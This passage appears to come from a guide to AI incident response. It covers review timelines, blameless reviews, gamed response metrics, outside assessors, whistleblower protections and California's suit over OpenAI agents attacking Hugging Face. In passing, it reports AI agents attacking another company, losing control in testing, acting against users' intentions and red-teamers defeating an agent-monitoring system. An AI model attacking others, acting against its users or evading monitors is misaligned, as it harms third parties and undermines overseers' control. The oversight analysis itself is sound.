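Within a day, the team can write a preliminary account that separates what people observed from what they infer. It should rank the competing explanations, list the missing evidence and record any disagreement among the investigators. Nobody should treat a developer's account as final until an outsider has tested it. The developer sees the evidence first, but has commercial and legal reasons to prefer a reassuring explanation. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face stood for about five weeks before METR and Redwood corrected it.

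### What goes into a post-incident review

A post-incident review needs a timeline, the causes, the main decisions and a list of actions. The timeline should show both what was happening and what responders knew at each point. Suppose the update to the hypothetical office agent, which wrongly deletes files in about 83 tasks an hour, went live at 9:00 on a Monday.

| Time | Tasks damaged so far | What responders knew | Decision |
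|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0 | The update had passed its tests | The product manager released it |
| 15:00 | 500 | 12 complaints, when 10 would be normal | The on-call engineer kept watching |
| 21:00 | 1,000 | 60 complaints, mostly about lost files | The engineer declared an incident |
| 21:20 | 1,030 | The cause was unknown | The commander turned off the delete function |

The decision at 15:00 turned out to allow another 500 damaged tasks, but the engineer had no reason to act on 12 complaints instead of 10. Suppose the reviewers then find that nine of the 12 were about lost files, which normally lead to one complaint a day, and that the engineer's screen showed only the total. Counting complaints by subject would probably catch the next such failure, but telling the engineer to be more careful would not.

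Each action needs one owner, a date and a test. For example, the head of monitoring might add the counts by 30 April, and a drill on 7 May would check that a rise in one subject sets off an alert. METR (2026) describes two of METR's own security incidents. After attackers stole a key to its accounts with AI providers, METR increased its monitoring, worked to remove false alerts and added spending alerts where it could. Its staff can check whether a spending alert exists more easily than whether monitoring has increased, unless someone has written down the size of the increase.

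### Reviews without personal blame

Google and many other software companies write reviews without blaming individuals, a practice with roots in aviation and medicine. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for the conditions that made a mistake likely. An engineer who expects punishment for the decision at 15:00 may leave the complaint figures out of the timeline, and the company would then never learn about the faulty screen. If the company replaced the engineer without fixing the screen, the next engineer could make the same mistake.

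The objection to blaming the process rather than individuals is that executives can hide behind it. Everyone may agree that the process failed without anyone having to answer for it. An on-call engineer has minutes to decide, often alone at night, while an executive who sets a launch date that leaves no time for testing has weeks and plenty of advice. It therefore seems wrong to be equally lenient with both.

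A company can meet part of the objection by recording who owned each major decision, what they knew and why they decided as they did. Naming someone shows that they had authority and does not imply that they were at fault. For the ExploitGym test, the record would include whoever approved running it with some safeguards off, whoever let it resume in July, and the on-call staff who advised against stopping it. The company should also assign decisions in advance and treat a failure to decide as a decision by the person responsible. Otherwise executives could avoid responsibility by putting off difficult decisions.

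Naming the person who owns a decision records who was responsible but doesn't impose consequences. Managers can act on their subordinates' decisions, but only the board can act on the chief executive's. Some officials want courts to hold chief executives accountable instead. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm allegedly caused by OpenAI. Internal discipline is still appropriate when someone hides evidence or knowingly breaks a rule, but a separate inquiry should handle it so that witnesses can speak freely to the reviewers.

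### Measuring the response, and gaming the measures

Managers can use a few measures to track whether the team is improving, but staff can make every one of them look better without responding to failures any better.

| Measure | Definition | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the failure to its recognition | Choose a later start | Also report the earliest sign anyone found |
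| Time to contain | From recognition to the end of the harm | Stop the clock at the first partial measure | Restart it if the harm continues |
| Time to notify | From a reasonable belief that an outsider is affected until someone there confirms reading the notice | Count an unread email, or put off reaching the belief | Log when the first evidence arrived |
| Time to repair | From recognition until the repair passes its watch period | Close the case when engineers release the patch | Have someone outside the team close it |
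| Recurrence | Share of repaired failures that return within six months | Record the return as a new problem | Compare new cases with old ones |
| Overdue actions | Actions unfinished on their original date | Move the date | Keep the original date on file |

OpenAI took 11 days or about eight weeks to detect the attack on Hugging Face, depending on the start date used. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the full timeline was public, gave the delay as "at least a week".

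Reclassifying incidents can distort several measures at once. Suppose a team takes two hours to contain each of 16 incidents and 50 hours to contain each of four others, an average of 11.6 hours. If a manager relabels the four slow ones as "research anomalies", the average falls to two hours and the number of incidents falls by a fifth. To discourage this, someone outside the team can check a random sample of the reports that the team decided were not incidents. If 20 out of 400 such reports should have been classed as incidents, a random sample of 50 has a better than 90% chance of including at least one of them.

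Totals depend just as much on definitions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, using information from four companies (The Decoder). Neither figure shows whether one company is safer than another, and a company that investigates thoroughly tends to have a higher total. Managers therefore shouldn't tie bonuses to a fall in the number of incidents.

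### What outside checks can see and compel

Outsiders differ in how much they can learn about a response and in whether they can force a company to do anything about it.

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Invited investigators | Records and staff that the company agrees to provide | Nothing |
| Embedded assessors | Selected models, data and staff, for weeks or months | Only what their contract promises |
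| Auditors required by law | Whatever the law entitles them to | An audit, even if the company is reluctant |
| Employees who report concerns | What they meet in their work | Nothing directly, but they can alert an authority that has powers |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Documents, testimony, payments and changes in practice |

### Independent investigators

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their August study and did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. But their agreement did not cover how OpenAI responded, so the study provides good evidence about the agents but very little about the response team.

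A company that invites investigators in can also gain influence over what they publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

In July METR proposed fuller investigations of the most serious incidents. Investigators would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They would also judge whether the planned repairs address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

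Outsiders can test a response before an incident. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR did a similar test at Anthropic in March. It also reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### The assessors OpenAI named in November

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators broader, "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for the first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* set out the terms.

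| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing whom they may interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, with a second study of monitoring not yet agreed |
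| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how a company and an assessor can divide control over a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

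Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An on-call engineer with doubts about a closed case is unlikely to raise them with Apollo if OpenAI must be involved first.

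Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

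None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This gap, which thezvi identifies, may be the most serious one for a response team. An assessor might discover that a monitor missed something, but none of them has to check whether responders follow OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires audits by law, so a company cannot cancel them after a bad year. Such an audit could fill the gap in OpenAI's programme if the auditor compared the response plan with what happened during incidents.

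How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company has promised. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework sets a repair deadline, so an auditor working from either framework alone could not call a three-week repair late. Auditors should also choose which cases to examine, including some that the company decided were not incidents. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also influence the result, as in financial auditing.

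### Staff who raise concerns

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

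Many response staff would have that protection, but it is narrow. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most incidents, and the law does not list outside assessors among those an employee may report to. The second limit became important in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it tolerates honest mistakes, and it agreed with the letter that the industry must ensure that advanced models' behaviour can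 still be monitored.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside study of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers say they coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

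OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, staff who work with investigators now have reason to share as little as possible. A company can make staff less wary by writing down, before an investigation starts, who may discuss what with whom, and by giving written reasons if it later accuses someone of breaking those rules.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time and criticised the company's safety culture. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had not met a single colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety in three and a half years. He wants AI companies to plan as carefully as those industries do, with several layers of protection against human error. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial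 and correct". A response team could act on it fairly cheaply by hiring an accident investigator from aviation or nuclear power to lead its reviews.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

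OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including detailed reports, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misalignment (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

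The state is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which may cover an attack that developers did not have to report under SB 53. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The order to change practices would probably matter more than these penalties. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, although a court could count violations differently.

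A court can compel evidence that an invited assessor cannot demand, such as messages about why a test continued. But it usually does so long after the event, and the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage staff from writing candid reviews. A company should tell reviewers that a court may read their work, but still have them record the facts. A missing or vague review will make it harder for the company to show that its staff acted reasonably.

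### When an executive refuses to withdraw a model

These arrangements face their hardest test when the response team recommends withdrawal and an executive refuses. In the earlier hypothetical bypass of a biological safeguard, the company reaches the limit of the risk it accepted at release after about 90 hours with the emergency filter in place. The commander recommends withdrawing the model, but the duty executive refuses because engineers expect a repair within two days and thousands of businesses depend on the service.

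On the earlier figures, the two extra days add an expected 0.33 successful attempts to get dangerous help, or about a 28% chance of at least one. The executive may fairly object that this assumes every attacker knows about the bypass. Some refusals will be right, but the executive should have to state the risk they are accepting, in figures if possible, rather than just write that the team should "continue to monitor".

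The record-keeper should write down the following within an hour, and store a copy that neither side can alter:

- the recommendation and its evidence, in the commander's words
- the executive's name, reasons and estimate of the risk
- any disagreement within the team
- the restrictions that stay in place
- what new evidence would reverse the decision, and when the refusal expires.

The commander should tell the chief executive and the people who run the safety framework at once, and the board's safety committee within 24 hours. If the chief executive refused, the commander should tell the committee immediately. The commander should not need permission to tell any of them. The refusal should expire after 24 hours unless the committee confirms it, and responders should keep every narrower restriction in force until then.

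The lawyer also needs to know when the company overrules its responders, because the incident may be reportable whatever the company decides about the model. The reporting rules in the EU, California and New York do not specifically require a company to disclose that it did so, but a report to a regulator should not imply that the responders agreed. The company should also tell any outside assessor, if the assessor's contract allows.

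Legal protection may come too late to save a responder's job, so the response plan should add its own. For a year after a refusal, the company could require the committee's approval before dismissing the commander, cutting their pay or removing their access, and give written reasons for any such step. The company could still dismiss a commander for misconduct, but the executive they had challenged could not do it alone. A commander who cannot in good conscience run the response on the executive's terms should be free to hand over command without penalty.

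The committee should review refusals each year, including those that ended well. If an executive took a 28% risk of harm five times, all five would end harmlessly about 19% of the time. A series of harmless outcomes is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and the committee will learn more from the reasons written down at the time.
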